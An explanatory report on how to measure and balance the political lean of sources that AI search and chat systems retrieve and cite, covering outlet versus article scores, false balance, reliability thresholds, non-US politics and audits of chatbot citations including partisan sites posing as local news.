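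The study covers social media, where people share stories that suit their politics. Green and colleagues say that outlet and story scores may be closer in other settings. A retriever selects articles that match the user's wording rather than ones that favor a party. If someone asks why tax cuts are good for growth, the closest match may well be an opinion piece arguing that they are. A question about what is in a tax bill is more likely to bring up a news report. The user's wording could therefore select among an outlet's articles much as partisan sharing does, although the study didn't test this.

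### What happens when a system retrieves one article

If five of an outlet's ten articles score −0.6 and the other five score +0.6, its average is 0, the same as that of an outlet whose ten articles all score 0. Both outlets would be rated centrist, but none of the first outlet's articles is near the centre. A system that retrieves an article and relies on its outlet's score will be off by 0.6 for every article from the first outlet and will make no error for the second.

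Retrieving more articles from the mixed outlet helps, if the system picks them at random:

| Articles retrieved | Chance that all lean the same way | Average distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.17 |

A retriever, however, picks articles that match the question. If the question is worded like a conservative argument, all four articles could come from the conservative half, and the outlet's average lean wouldn't predict the lean of the articles the user gets.

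The problem also affects a system that takes one article each from the left, the centre and the right. Suppose the left-wing article scores −0.6, the right-wing one scores +0.6, and the centre article comes from the mixed outlet. That article scores either −0.6 or +0.6, so the user always gets two articles from one side and one from the other, and the average is −0.2 or +0.2 rather than 0. The tilts might cancel out over many questions, but each user reads only the answer to their own question.

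Using an outlet's average score can mislead an audit even when it covers thousands of citations. Suppose a newspaper's output is 80% news reports at −0.2 and 20% opinion pieces at +0.8, so its average is 0. If an AI system cites only the news reports, an auditor who uses the outlet's score will record every citation as 0 when the true figure is −0.2. Adding more citations won't fix this, because each one has the same error. Outlet scores are more reliable when the cited articles resemble the outlet's whole output, which an auditor can check by reading a sample of them.

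### Scoring articles instead of outlets

The easiest improvement is to rate an outlet's news and opinion separately, as AllSides does for The New York Times. Many sites mark opinion pieces in the web address or at the top of the page, so a retriever can often distinguish them from news. Separate ratings would have distinguished the Journal's most conservative opinion pieces from the reports that Democrats liked to share. They would do little for Mediaite, or for an outlet whose news reports vary widely.

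Audience scores for single articles are a poor fit for retrieval because they require many shares. With the spread of shares Green and colleagues found for the Times, a story needs about 230 shares before the 99% margin of error falls to 0.1. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news may fetch an article that hardly anyone has shared yet. Shares also make an article's audience look more partisan than it is. On Facebook, people who shared or reacted to stories were more politically divided than those who clicked on them or only saw them.

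AI models can score an article as soon as it appears, but they make too many mistakes to replace outlet ratings everywhere. The best model in *Left, Right, or Center?* matched fewer than half of AllSides' labels. Even Ad Fontes' own model is off by four points on average, which is enough to move an article from +4, in the middle band, to +8, outside it.

Whether an article's machine score is better than its outlet's average depends on how much the outlet's articles vary. If they typically lie two points from the average, using the average gives a typical error of two points, which is better than the model's four. If they typically lie 15 points from it, the model is much better. A developer can also combine the two by giving the article's score a weight of

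s² / (s² + e²)

and the outlet's average the rest, where s is the typical spread of the outlet's articles and e is the typical error of the model. With an error of four points, the article's score gets a weight of 20% for the uniform outlet and 93% for the varied one. This works only if the model's errors don't favour one side. It also requires a figure for each outlet's spread, which Ad Fontes could calculate from the article scores it already has.

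Even an accurate score for an article may not measure what a developer wants to balance. The Journal articles that Democrats shared most contained good news for their party, but an article can please Democrats because a Republican did badly that day. If a developer balanced sources by their appeal to each party, the system would have to match each such article with bad news about Democrats, even in a week when there was none.

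## What balancing left against right leaves out

A developer could have an accurate left-right rating for every article and use it to give each user equal shares of material from the left, centre and right. The AI's answers could still leave out views that both sides reject and stories that one side ignored. They could also give a false claim as much room as a true one. Outside the United States, left and right might not be the positions that need balancing.

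### What a single scale does well

Almost anyone can understand a left-right scale. Vanessa Otero of Ad Fontes Media admitted to Poynter that "some nuance has to go away when it's a graphic", but argued that some people will never read a longer analysis and need a shortcut. Developers also have a practical reason to prefer a single axis. If each axis has three positions, one axis gives a system three categories to fill, two give it nine, and three give it 27, which is more than a retriever can cover with ten articles.

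The scale also fits American politics well. D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2022), in *Machine-learning media bias*, showed this without asking anyone which outlets were left or right. They collected articles that 100 outlets, including the largest American newspapers, published in 2019 and 2020, and used the 779,174 that dealt with topics such as abortion, guns and immigration. They removed direct quotations to count only journalists' own words, then looked for phrases that help identify which outlet published an article. In coverage of the Black Lives Matter protests, for example, the conservative site PJ Media used the word "riots" 0.97 times per article, Fox News 0.12 times and The New York Times 0.02 times.

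A statistical model then gave every phrase and every outlet a position on three axes. In the version that usually fitted best, the expected number of times an outlet uses a phrase is

exp(w₀u₀v₀ + w₁u₁v₁ + w₂u₂v₂)

where the u's are the phrase's positions, the v's are the outlet's positions and the w's are the weights of the axes. The first term mostly reflects how common the phrase is and how much the outlet publishes. The other two capture differences in wording. If the second term is 0.7, the outlet uses the phrase about twice as often as the first term alone would predict. If it is −0.7, the outlet uses it about half as often.

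On Black Lives Matter, the second axis separated left-leaning from right-leaning outlets much as AllSides does. Outlets' positions on this axis correlated at 0.90 with their positions on abortion, 0.85 on censorship by technology companies, and 0.78 on both guns and immigration. In American politics, people's views on abortion and street protests usually go together, although one doesn't logically determine the other. A developer who balanced outlets on one of these issues would come close to balancing them on the others.

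### The establishment dimension

The outlets lined up differently on military spending, where CNN came out next to Fox News and the conservative magazine National Review. On this topic, outlets differed in how readily they accept claims by governments and large corporations, a tendency D'Alonzo and Tegmark call establishment bias. The table shows how many times per article four outlets used three phrases.

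| Outlet | Politics | "military industrial complex" | "militarism" | "defense spending" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Canary | Left | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| The American Conservative | Right | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| CNN | Left | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Fox News | Right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

A system could balance left against right by pairing CNN with Fox News, or The Canary with The American Conservative. Readers of the second pair would often see the argument that arms makers and their allies in government push up military budgets, which readers of the first pair might never see.

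The same problem arises in coverage of foreign intervention. In 2019 the United States recognised Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as the country's interim president. Pro-establishment outlets tended to use the phrase "interim president", while establishment-critical ones wrote about "regime change" and "imperialism". A left-leaning and a right-leaning article could have disagreed about Donald Trump's handling of the crisis while both assuming that Guaidó was the rightful leader. Neither would have included the view that Washington should not choose Venezuela's president.

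Outlets' positions on Venezuela correlated at 0.90 with their positions on military spending. The correlation was 0.75 for both nuclear weapons and the war in Yemen. When D'Alonzo and Tegmark compared all their topics this way, the topics fell into two groups, one that divided outlets mainly by left and right and another that divided them mainly by their attitude to the establishment. A developer could therefore keep the left-right scale for abortion and guns, and check the establishment dimension only for subjects such as war and foreign policy.

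Averaging across topics can hide an outlet's political leanings. The American Conservative is clearly right-wing on abortion and immigration and left-wing on foreign intervention, so its average is close to neutral. A developer who used it as a centre source would get a conservative article on immigration and an anti-interventionist one on Venezuela. Opponents of war are generally hard to place on a left-right scale. AllSides rated the site Antiwar.com as right-wing, but the phrase method put it on the left.

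The method makes some obvious mistakes. It placed Jacobin, a socialist magazine, on the right because Jacobin often uses the word "socialism", which right-wing outlets mostly use as a term of abuse. The establishment axis may also partly measure an outlet's size. D'Alonzo and Tegmark interpreted the axis using an outside classification that draws on Wikipedia's lists of alternative media, and the outlets it classes as critical of the establishment tend to be small. A small opinion site typically argues about the defence budget, while a large newsroom mostly reports it, and that alone would affect their wording. Still, size can't explain why a left-wing and a right-wing outlet both use a phrase that CNN and Fox News avoid. The two outlets seem to share a criticism that a left-right scale doesn't register.

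### Stories that one side ignores

Outlets also show their politics by what they choose to cover. *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets* (Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton, 2025) points out that most research on media bias has looked at wording and ignored cases where an outlet avoids a topic or an event.

Side-by-side comparisons can also miss stories. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* describes how each AllSides round-up starts from a single news event. If right-leaning outlets skipped an event, there is no article from the right to include, and the event may not appear at all. Choosing centre outlets doesn't solve this. Julie Mastrine of AllSides told Poynter that these outlets "might be omitting certain stories that are important to people", and advised reading across the spectrum.

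Some raters, such as Ad Fontes, consider an article's choice of topic and what it leaves out when they score its bias. Omissions may therefore move an outlet's score to the left or right, but the score doesn't give a retriever the missing article.

Researchers can measure story selection by comparing the share of articles each newspaper devotes to a topic. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) takes each newspaper's share and subtracts the average across all newspapers. Using shares prevents a newspaper that publishes a lot from dominating the result. The study's chart leaves out newspapers that never covered the topic, so a researcher has to add them back with a share of zero, which can change the result a lot. Suppose three newspapers devote 4%, 2% and 0% of their articles to a corruption case. The average is 2%, so the second newspaper looks typical. If the third is left out, the average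 rises to 3%, the second seems to be neglecting the case, and the comparison omits the newspaper that ignored it completely.

Coverage of climate change shows how much newspapers can differ in the number of articles they publish on a topic. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, randomly sampled articles that mentioned climate change in 17 newspapers between 2005 and 2019. In Britain, 520 of the sampled articles that dealt with the causes of climate change came from the left-leaning Guardian and its sister paper, the Observer, and only 80 from the right-leaning Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday. In Canada the gap was much smaller, with 152 from the Toronto Star and 120 from the conservative National Post. These counts are not adjusted for how much each newspaper publishes, so part of the British gap may exist because the Guardian publishes more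 articles overall.

Giving left and right equal shares can hide a gap in coverage from users. Ground News' page about Florida's vaccine mandates, for example, listed roughly 26 articles from left-leaning outlets and three from right-leaning ones. A system that balances its sources would use the three as heavily as the 26, and the user wouldn't learn that few right-leaning outlets had covered the story. Ground News at least displays the imbalance, though its page doesn't show whether right-leaning outlets avoided the subject or Ground News follows fewer of them.

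The problem is worst when a user asks an open question, such as what happened in politics this week. The system then has to choose the stories as well as the sources. If it picks only events that both sides covered, it will miss a scandal that one side is ignoring. It would do better to look at which stories each side's outlets cover most, and tell the user when almost all coverage of a story comes from one side.

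### False balance

Giving two claims equal space when the evidence for them is unequal, known as false balance, can also make an answer less accurate. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is the best-known study of it. It used a random sample of 636 news stories about global warming, excluding opinion pieces, published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal.

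Of the 340 stories that dealt with the causes of warming, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation could explain all of it. Another 35.29% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the scientific consensus. Only 6.18% emphasised doubts about the human role, and 5.88% presented only the case for a human role. The reporters were mostly following a professional rule, not taking the sceptics' side. That rule works well for political disputes, but scientists had largely settled this question.

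The study also looked at coverage of what governments should do about warming. According to ScienceBlog, it classed 78% of articles as balanced on that question and treated this as bias too. The journalist John Fleck accepted that false balance about the science was a real problem, but he objected on his blog, Inkstain (2008), that this confuses what the science shows with what people ought to do about it. In an earlier post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), he cited surveys in which most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, which makes it less clear that balanced coverage had misled them.

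Fleck's distinction is useful for AI systems. Whether humans are warming the planet is a question of evidence, and a system shouldn't give both sides equal space. Whether to tax carbon also depends on how people weigh costs now against harm later, so a range of political views is appropriate. A user's question often involves both. If someone asks whether their country should cut emissions, a system that balances whole articles may bring in a dispute about the science along with a legitimate argument about cost.

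False balance has become much rarer in newspaper coverage of climate change. McAllister and colleagues found that 90% of 2,662 relevant articles represented the science accurately, while 5.6% were falsely balanced and 4.2% denied or played down the human role. The earlier study used different newspapers and categories, so the size of the change is uncertain. But the later study included letters and editorials, which should have made contrarian articles easier to find.

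A system that balances sources could bring some of it back. In the British part of the sample, 95% of the Guardian's articles were accurate, compared with 72.5% of the Mail's. If a system picked two random articles from the Guardian, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was inaccurate. If it picked one from each newspaper, the chance would be 31%. Both articles would still be accurate more than two-thirds of the time, so using a right-leaning source doesn't necessarily mean repeating a false claim. The risk is probably higher when a user asks whether climate change is a hoax, because the retriever will look for articles that discuss that idea.

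Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how false balance affects readers. He showed participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. In one version, according to his employer, the University of Waterloo, the experts were economists whom the University of Chicago had surveyed. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed with each other. They were worse than those who saw only the numbers at telling issues on which the experts mostly agreed from issues on which they were divided. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe that there was a consensus.

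Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, not what people believed themselves. An experiment on climate change in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* measured both. People who read a falsely balanced article thought scientists agreed less than people who hadn't read it did (p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). The article had no significant effect on whether they accepted that humans cause warming, or on their support for climate policies. One article may be too little to change people's minds about a subject they have heard about for years.

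Northwestern University (2022) reports a more worrying result from its own experiments, in which false balance led people to doubt the scientific consensus. A statement that emphasised the consensus reduced the weight that readers gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's participants had the exact numbers and still misjudged the agreement, but the two findings can both be right, because a clear statement may help readers without fully cancelling the effect of two opposing quotations. One sentence about the consensus in an AI answer therefore probably won't make up for several paragraphs that present the two sides as equals.

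Some critics think that journalists have overcorrected. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who writes about climate policy, argues that the idea of "balance as bias" drove certain voices out of the established media and left little disagreement in climate reporting. He notes that a 2021 paper on a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest received eight times as much coverage as the most widely covered peer-reviewed climate paper of 2020, although it had not yet been peer-reviewed. Journalists who stop looking for dissent on settled questions may also stop looking for it on open ones, such as how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave.

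### A reliability floor and equal shares

The obvious way to keep false claims out is to require every outlet to meet a minimum reliability rating. If more outlets fall below that minimum on one side than on the other, the requirement conflicts with equal shares for left and right.

MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study of a similar conflict on Twitter. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. To find out whether the two groups had behaved differently beforehand, the researchers looked at the links each had shared in the month before the election.

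To judge the links, the researchers took the 20 highest-volume news sites in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy the 60 sites were. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, whichever set of ratings was used. The researchers found the same kind of association in seven other datasets, which included data from 16 countries.

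The balanced groups make it hard to blame the result on left-wing fact-checkers, but they don't rule out every bias. People may trust a site partly because they have heard of it, which would favour large, established outlets over small ones, whatever their politics. The users were also unusually active in politics, and David Rand, one of the researchers, warned that they don't represent Americans in general.

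In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) addressed the question without rating outlets. They studied Community Notes, the system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, Republicans wrote 60% of the posts on which users proposed notes, but 70% of the posts whose notes were rated helpful. That is 2.3 times as many as Democrats, although two simpler ways of identifying users' politics gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

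The gap widened when notes required agreement across the political divide, whereas it should have narrowed if Democrats had been attaching unfair notes to Republican posts. Republicans also didn't post more than Democrats overall. This is strong evidence that the difference is real, at least for English-language posts on X in that period.

But neither study counts outlets. Four times as many low-quality links could come from a handful of popular sites, and a floor that removed only those sites would leave plenty of right-leaning outlets. Otero did count outlets in Ad Fontes' ratings, and found 204 left-leaning ones scoring over 40 for reliability but only 19 right-leaning ones. If a developer set the floor at 40 and took 300 articles from each side, each left-leaning outlet would supply an average of 1.5 articles and each right-leaning one about 16. If the developer instead took the same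 number from every outlet, right-leaning outlets would supply only about 9% of the articles from the two sides.

The developer could also set a lower floor for the right, but this would be unfair to conservatives in a different way, because users would read the left's case in careful reporting and the right's case in articles with more mistakes. So anyone who wants a fair hearing for conservative views should want some floor. But a strict floor has a drawback too, because 19 outlets can't represent every kind of conservative. If most of them are established newspapers and magazines, populists and many right-wing critics of the establishment will be missing.

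The argument for a minimum standard of accuracy is that no political principle entitles an outlet to be included if it regularly publishes false stories. Kelly McBride, an expert on journalism ethics at Poynter, thinks bias charts emphasise the wrong thing, because the quality of an outlet's reporting and editing is more useful to readers than its lean. In the blog post *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI*, rsokolsnyder (2026) argues that equal representation makes sense only if the competing views start from the same facts, which in a polarised country they often don't. The post proposes judging AI systems by whether their information is accurate and their sources are visible.

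The case against is that whoever decides what counts as reliable may be biased too. The same blog post reports that when its author and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate the sources it had used, it gave consistent verdicts and called Wikipedia untrustworthy most of the time. The post treats this built-in sense of credibility as a form of bias. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily biased, but users can't see how the model arrived at them or challenge them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, the Icelandic study, similarly warns that a list of approved sources improves reliability but concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it.

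A reliability floor also can't prevent accurate reporting from being used to mislead. Goel, Green and colleagues show in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* how people use true articles from reliable outlets to support misleading stories. For instance, an accurate report of one crime by an immigrant can be used as evidence of a crime wave that doesn't exist. An AI model could make the same mistake even if all its sources pass the floor.

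On the whole, the evidence favours a low reliability threshold that excludes outlets with a record of inventing stories over a high one that requires ranking respectable outlets against each other. People of different politics are more likely to agree about whether a story was fabricated than about whether a newspaper deserves 35 points or 45. The developer should also publish the list of excluded outlets so that critics can dispute individual decisions.

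### Other countries, other divisions

American categories work badly in countries with more than two large parties. Ad Fontes now measures many foreign outlets against their own country's politics, which makes the midpoint more sensible, but the scale still has only one dimension.

In Finland, many outlets have no obvious place on a left-right scale. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026), a study of the country's climate politics, sorted news sites into mainstream, tabloid, financial, partisan and fringe outlets. The partisan category includes one site close to the Centre Party, one close to the Christian Democrats and one that was once the Greens' official publication. The Centre Party traditionally represents farmers and rural areas, so a newspaper that shares its views isn't "centre" in the American sense. A developer who wanted equal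 shares of left, centre and right would have to force these sites into categories the study didn't use. Most of the large outlets, including the public broadcaster Yle, would probably end up in the centre.

Using more categories than left and right also creates difficulties. For the 2024 European elections, *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026) divided politics into five families, including the radical left and the Greens, and assigned each outlet to the family that its news items mentioned most often. This is a reasonable way to study which parties get attention, but it would fail as a measure of lean because a newspaper that attacked the radical right every day would count as radical-right.

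In some countries the main division may be between outlets that support the government and outlets that don't. Elejalde, Ferres and Herder (2018), in *On the nature of real and perceived bias in the mainstream media*, used tweets to estimate the political and socio-economic positions of Chilean outlets and found that the outlets favoured the ruling parties. A left-right rating will capture this if the outlets agree with those parties, but if they support whoever is in power, their ratings will be wrong after the next change of government.

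Some political questions cut across left and right. Iceland, for example, scheduled a referendum for August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union, which people can oppose from the left or from the right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* therefore used a national survey of media use and political views to place outlets on two axes, left to right and nationalist to internationalist. An outlet's position on each axis is the share of its audience at one end minus the share at the other, compared with the same figure for the whole population. If 40% of an outlet's readers are internationalist and 25% are nationalist, its score is +0.15 before the comparison.

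The news outlets that the AI system cited leaned right of the population but were close to it on nationalism, which mattered more for the vote. An auditor with only a left-right scale would have reported a bias and missed the similarity on nationalism.

Matching the public on average is different from giving each side an equal share, which would have been very difficult. Only two of the 11 outlets in the survey, the broadcaster Útvarp Saga and the website Fréttin.is, had audiences that leaned nationalist, and the study's expert reviewers had flagged both as poor-quality sources. Excluding flagged outlets would have left none with a nationalist audience, while including them and giving each side an equal share would have meant relying on those two for half the material. The researchers acknowledge that their reviewers, students with a background in European affairs, might have had pro-EU views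 that affected their judgement.

A service in this position could take the facts from the most reliable reporting available and the arguments against membership from parliamentary speeches and the campaign's publications, clearly labelled as such. Those documents are good evidence of what opponents of membership think, even if no newspaper on their side would pass a reliability test.

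## Which sources AI answers cite, and what share would be balanced

Before balancing an AI system's sources, a developer needs to know what the system cites. Researchers have counted citations in everyday conversations, in election answers and in an Icelandic public information service. These counts alone don't show whether a system is biased, because many cited pages have no bias rating. Even when every page has one, someone has to decide what share each side should get.

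### News citations in everyday use

Yang's audit of twelve search models used conversations from March to May 2025, so the models are now old. The conversations came from a website where people ask a question, see two models' answers side by side and choose the better one. News outlets received 9% of the citations, and Yang sorted these by audience score, with cut-offs at −0.33 and +0.33.

| Provider | News as a share of all citations | Left | Centre | Right |
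|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19.1% | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 7.9% | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 7.7% | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

The paper's text swaps the centre shares shown here for Google and Perplexity. That is almost certainly a mistake, because each provider's shares add up to about 100% only in the order shown here.

Perplexity's models cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and OpenAI's models nearly 50 times as often. Only about 300 of almost 33,000 news citations went to right-leaning outlets. Yang describes this as a pronounced liberal bias. The gap remained after Yang accounted for the topic and purpose of each question and the user's country.

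Yang's wide centre category includes The Wall Street Journal and the Daily Mail as well as The New York Times and CNN, so narrower cut-offs would raise both the left and right shares. Yang also counts the Associated Press as centre, but AllSides rates it Left. The agency received 12.2% of the OpenAI models' news citations, so using the AllSides rating for it would raise OpenAI's left share from 14.5% to about 27%.

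Yang classifies some foreign outlets as left-leaning, including Le Monde, El País, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC, because the Americans who shared their links were mostly Democrats. The left-leaning share of citations was about 10 points higher for users in Mexico and Russia who asked questions in English than for users in the United States. This may simply be because the models cited more foreign sites for them.

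The models cited about one news article for every two responses, so most answers could not have included one article each from the left, centre and right. Answers about recipes or football scores don't need to. But an audit of everyday use can therefore measure balance only across many answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

Yang also tested whether users preferred answers with a particular political mix of sources. The test used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score based on features such as its length and its share of left-leaning sources. If two answers score a and b, the probability that a user prefers the first is

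1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Yang analyzed 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose a winner. Neither the political lean nor the quality of the news sources had a statistically significant effect on the choice. Answer length mattered most, and users tended to prefer longer answers.

This suggests that a developer could change the mix of sources without annoying many users, and that a developer who relies on user votes to improve a system won't notice a lean in its sources. But someone asking about a new phone has little reason to care about the politics of the site that reviewed it, so a test limited to political questions might give a different result.

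### Election answers and sources without a lean

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) recorded what five models searched for and cited when asked about the American midterms of November 2026. They asked the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the last 18 days of the campaign, and collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model per race each day.

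When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources. GPT's most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was PBS, and Grok's was The New York Times. The result for Grok is surprising given its conservative reputation and Elon Musk's hostility to the established media, and it suggests that a developer's politics are a poor guide to the sources its model will cite.

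Yang found similar differences between companies in 2025. The study compared models on a scale from 0, meaning that two models cite no news sites in common, to 1, meaning that they cite the same sites in the same proportions. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. An audit of one company's chatbot is therefore weak evidence of which news sites a competitor's chatbot cites.

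Many of the election sources were not news outlets. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also used Wikipedia and polls. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events such as elections, more often than any site that averages polls.

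Bias ratings are a poor fit for this mixture of sources. A state election office that explains how to register has no obvious lean, and rating companies may not have scored campaign sites, which do, because they aren't news outlets. If a model cites Democratic campaign sites 15 times and Republican ones 5 times, an auditor who looks up only news outlets will leave out all 20 citations, even though their politics are clearer than a newspaper's. It would be better to check whether the model cites both candidates' campaign sites in each race or only one.

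Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets, so if an auditor gives every Yahoo page the same rating, a conservative column and a liberal one will count the same. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to record the original publisher of each article.

The models also searched for different kinds of information. Miyazaki and Thompson report that Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for 6%, while GPT and Gemini concentrated on positions and hardly looked for polls. Answers that cite the same political mix of outlets could therefore still differ in whether they tell a voter who is ahead or what the candidates want to do.

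Some audits combine sourcing with other faults. In May 2026 the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. A developer can't tell from the 90% figure how much of the problem better sources would fix.

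### Partisan sites that look like local news

A voter who sees CNN cited probably knows something about it, but is less likely to know anything about the Alaska Independent. Journalists use the term "pink slime" for sites that look like independent local newspapers but serve a political cause.

NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with questions about candidates and issues that 12 pink slime sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, had recently covered. Its analysts published the results in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them at length. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 responses. In 7.7% of responses, a pink slime site was the only source cited within the answer, although a list at the end included others.

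ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. These percentages come from only 24 answers per chatbot. Perplexity's 54.2% and Claude's 50% differ by a single answer, so the difference is no reason to prefer either chatbot.

NewsGuard built its questions from topics that the sites had covered. The 48.2% therefore measures how often chatbots cite a pink slime site when one has relevant material, not how often they cite one across all election answers. Such sites may often have relevant material on local races, where few other outlets publish anything. NewsGuard sells reliability labels, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

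Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the responses and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this may be due more to how often the progressive sites post than to bias in the chatbots. Supporters of both parties fund such sites. *Pink Slime*, a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, found that the vast majority belonged to the Metric Media network, which has more than 1,100 sites and ties to conservative and pro-business groups. The side with more sites does not necessarily publish more articles or get more citations.

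In Alaska, both sides set up publications to influence the Senate race. Novaknown reports that American Independent Media publishes The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, publishes The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, the local outlet that identified the publishers, had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

A month after NewsGuard's audit, NPR reported on a network of websites posing as local news, whose owners it could not identify. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer, praised the detail of his plan and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Its source code labelled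 the stories as news articles and described the site as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan.

The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. The ten belong to a network of 37 sites that mostly promote Democrats. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 responses in NPR's test, about half the total, cited the network. It adds that each of the ten candidates is also the only subject of a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them.

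Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns have good reason to write material for chatbots to find, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. Chatbots can avoid promoting such sites, and according to Huo, Google's products did. A developer could also detect the Beacon with a simple check, because all its stories are about the same politician, which isn't true of a real local newspaper.

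### What a lookup table does with an unrated site

Most audits and source-balancing schemes look up each cited web address in a table of ratings, and a new partisan site usually won't be in the table. For example, DomainDemo's audience scores come from links people shared before May 2022, but The Alaska Independent's address was registered in May 2026. A panel could rate the site sooner, though perhaps not before the election it was set up to influence.

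Reported coverage figures can hide this gap. The audience scores covered 98.6% of the news citations in Yang's audit, but Yang had first used a list of known news sites to decide which citations were news. A lookalike missing from that list would fall among the 60.1% of all citations that the audit left unclassified, rather than count as unrated news.

An auditor has to decide how to treat sites that have no bias rating. Suppose an AI system answers questions about a House race with ten citations. Two are to left-leaning outlets, four to centrist ones, two to right-leaning ones, and two to unrated sites that pose as local news and promote the Democrat.

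| Treatment of the two disguised sites | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor drops them | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| The auditor counts them as centre | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| The auditor reads them and counts them as left | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The system cited twice as many sources on the left as on the right, but with either of the first two methods, the auditor would report that the two sides were perfectly balanced.

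An auditor who can't read every unrated page can at least report how much they might matter. If left-leaning outlets receive a share L of all citations and a share u has no rating, the true left share lies somewhere between

L and L + u

If 20% of citations go to left-rated sources and 40% go to unrated ones, the left's actual share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Most of the unrated pages may be nonpartisan, such as those from election offices and encyclopedias, so an auditor can narrow the range by sorting them by type. The auditor should then start reading the unrated sites that present themselves as news.

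A developer who balances sources faces the same choice with higher stakes. If the system treats unrated sites as centrist, the Kalamazoo Beacon can take a place meant for a neutral source. If it admits only rated outlets, it excludes the Beacon, but also state election offices and any real local newspaper that no company has rated. For questions about a small town, that newspaper may be the only good source. The safest compromise is probably to admit official sites separately, and unrated news sites only after someone has checked who runs them.

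### The same Icelandic service with two different results

The American audits found more citations of left-leaning sources than of right-leaning ones. The Icelandic study, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, examined a service that uses Google's Gemini to answer questions about the European Union and found a tilt to the right.

The web-search version of the service answered 287 questions. The researchers could match 153 of its references to nine outlets in their national survey of media use, and 57% of those were to outlets whose audiences leaned right. On the survey's left-right axis, the references averaged +0.17, compared with nearly zero for the population.

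The service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. RÚV is the country's most widely used news source, and more people consider it politically independent than any other outlet in the survey.

These results did not hold when the researchers reran the same questions for another experiment, using the same model, the same search tool and almost the same instructions. This time the cited outlets scored −0.01, which matches the population, and the system cited RÚV 50 times. The second run took place a few days later and required the model to put its citations in a separate, structured list instead of at the end of its answer. The researchers couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible.

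An audit describes one configuration of a system during one period. A company could change its citation format for technical reasons and, without noticing, shift the cited sources from right-leaning to neutral. Auditors should repeat their tests before concluding that a model has a stable lean, and developers should repeat them after every update.

The second experiment also tested whether the developer could steer the system by listing trusted sites in its instructions. Those sites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. The list did not change the number of citations to RÚV or the average lean of the cited outlets. A developer who wants particular shares for left, centre and right probably has to enforce them in the retriever rather than just ask the model to respect them.

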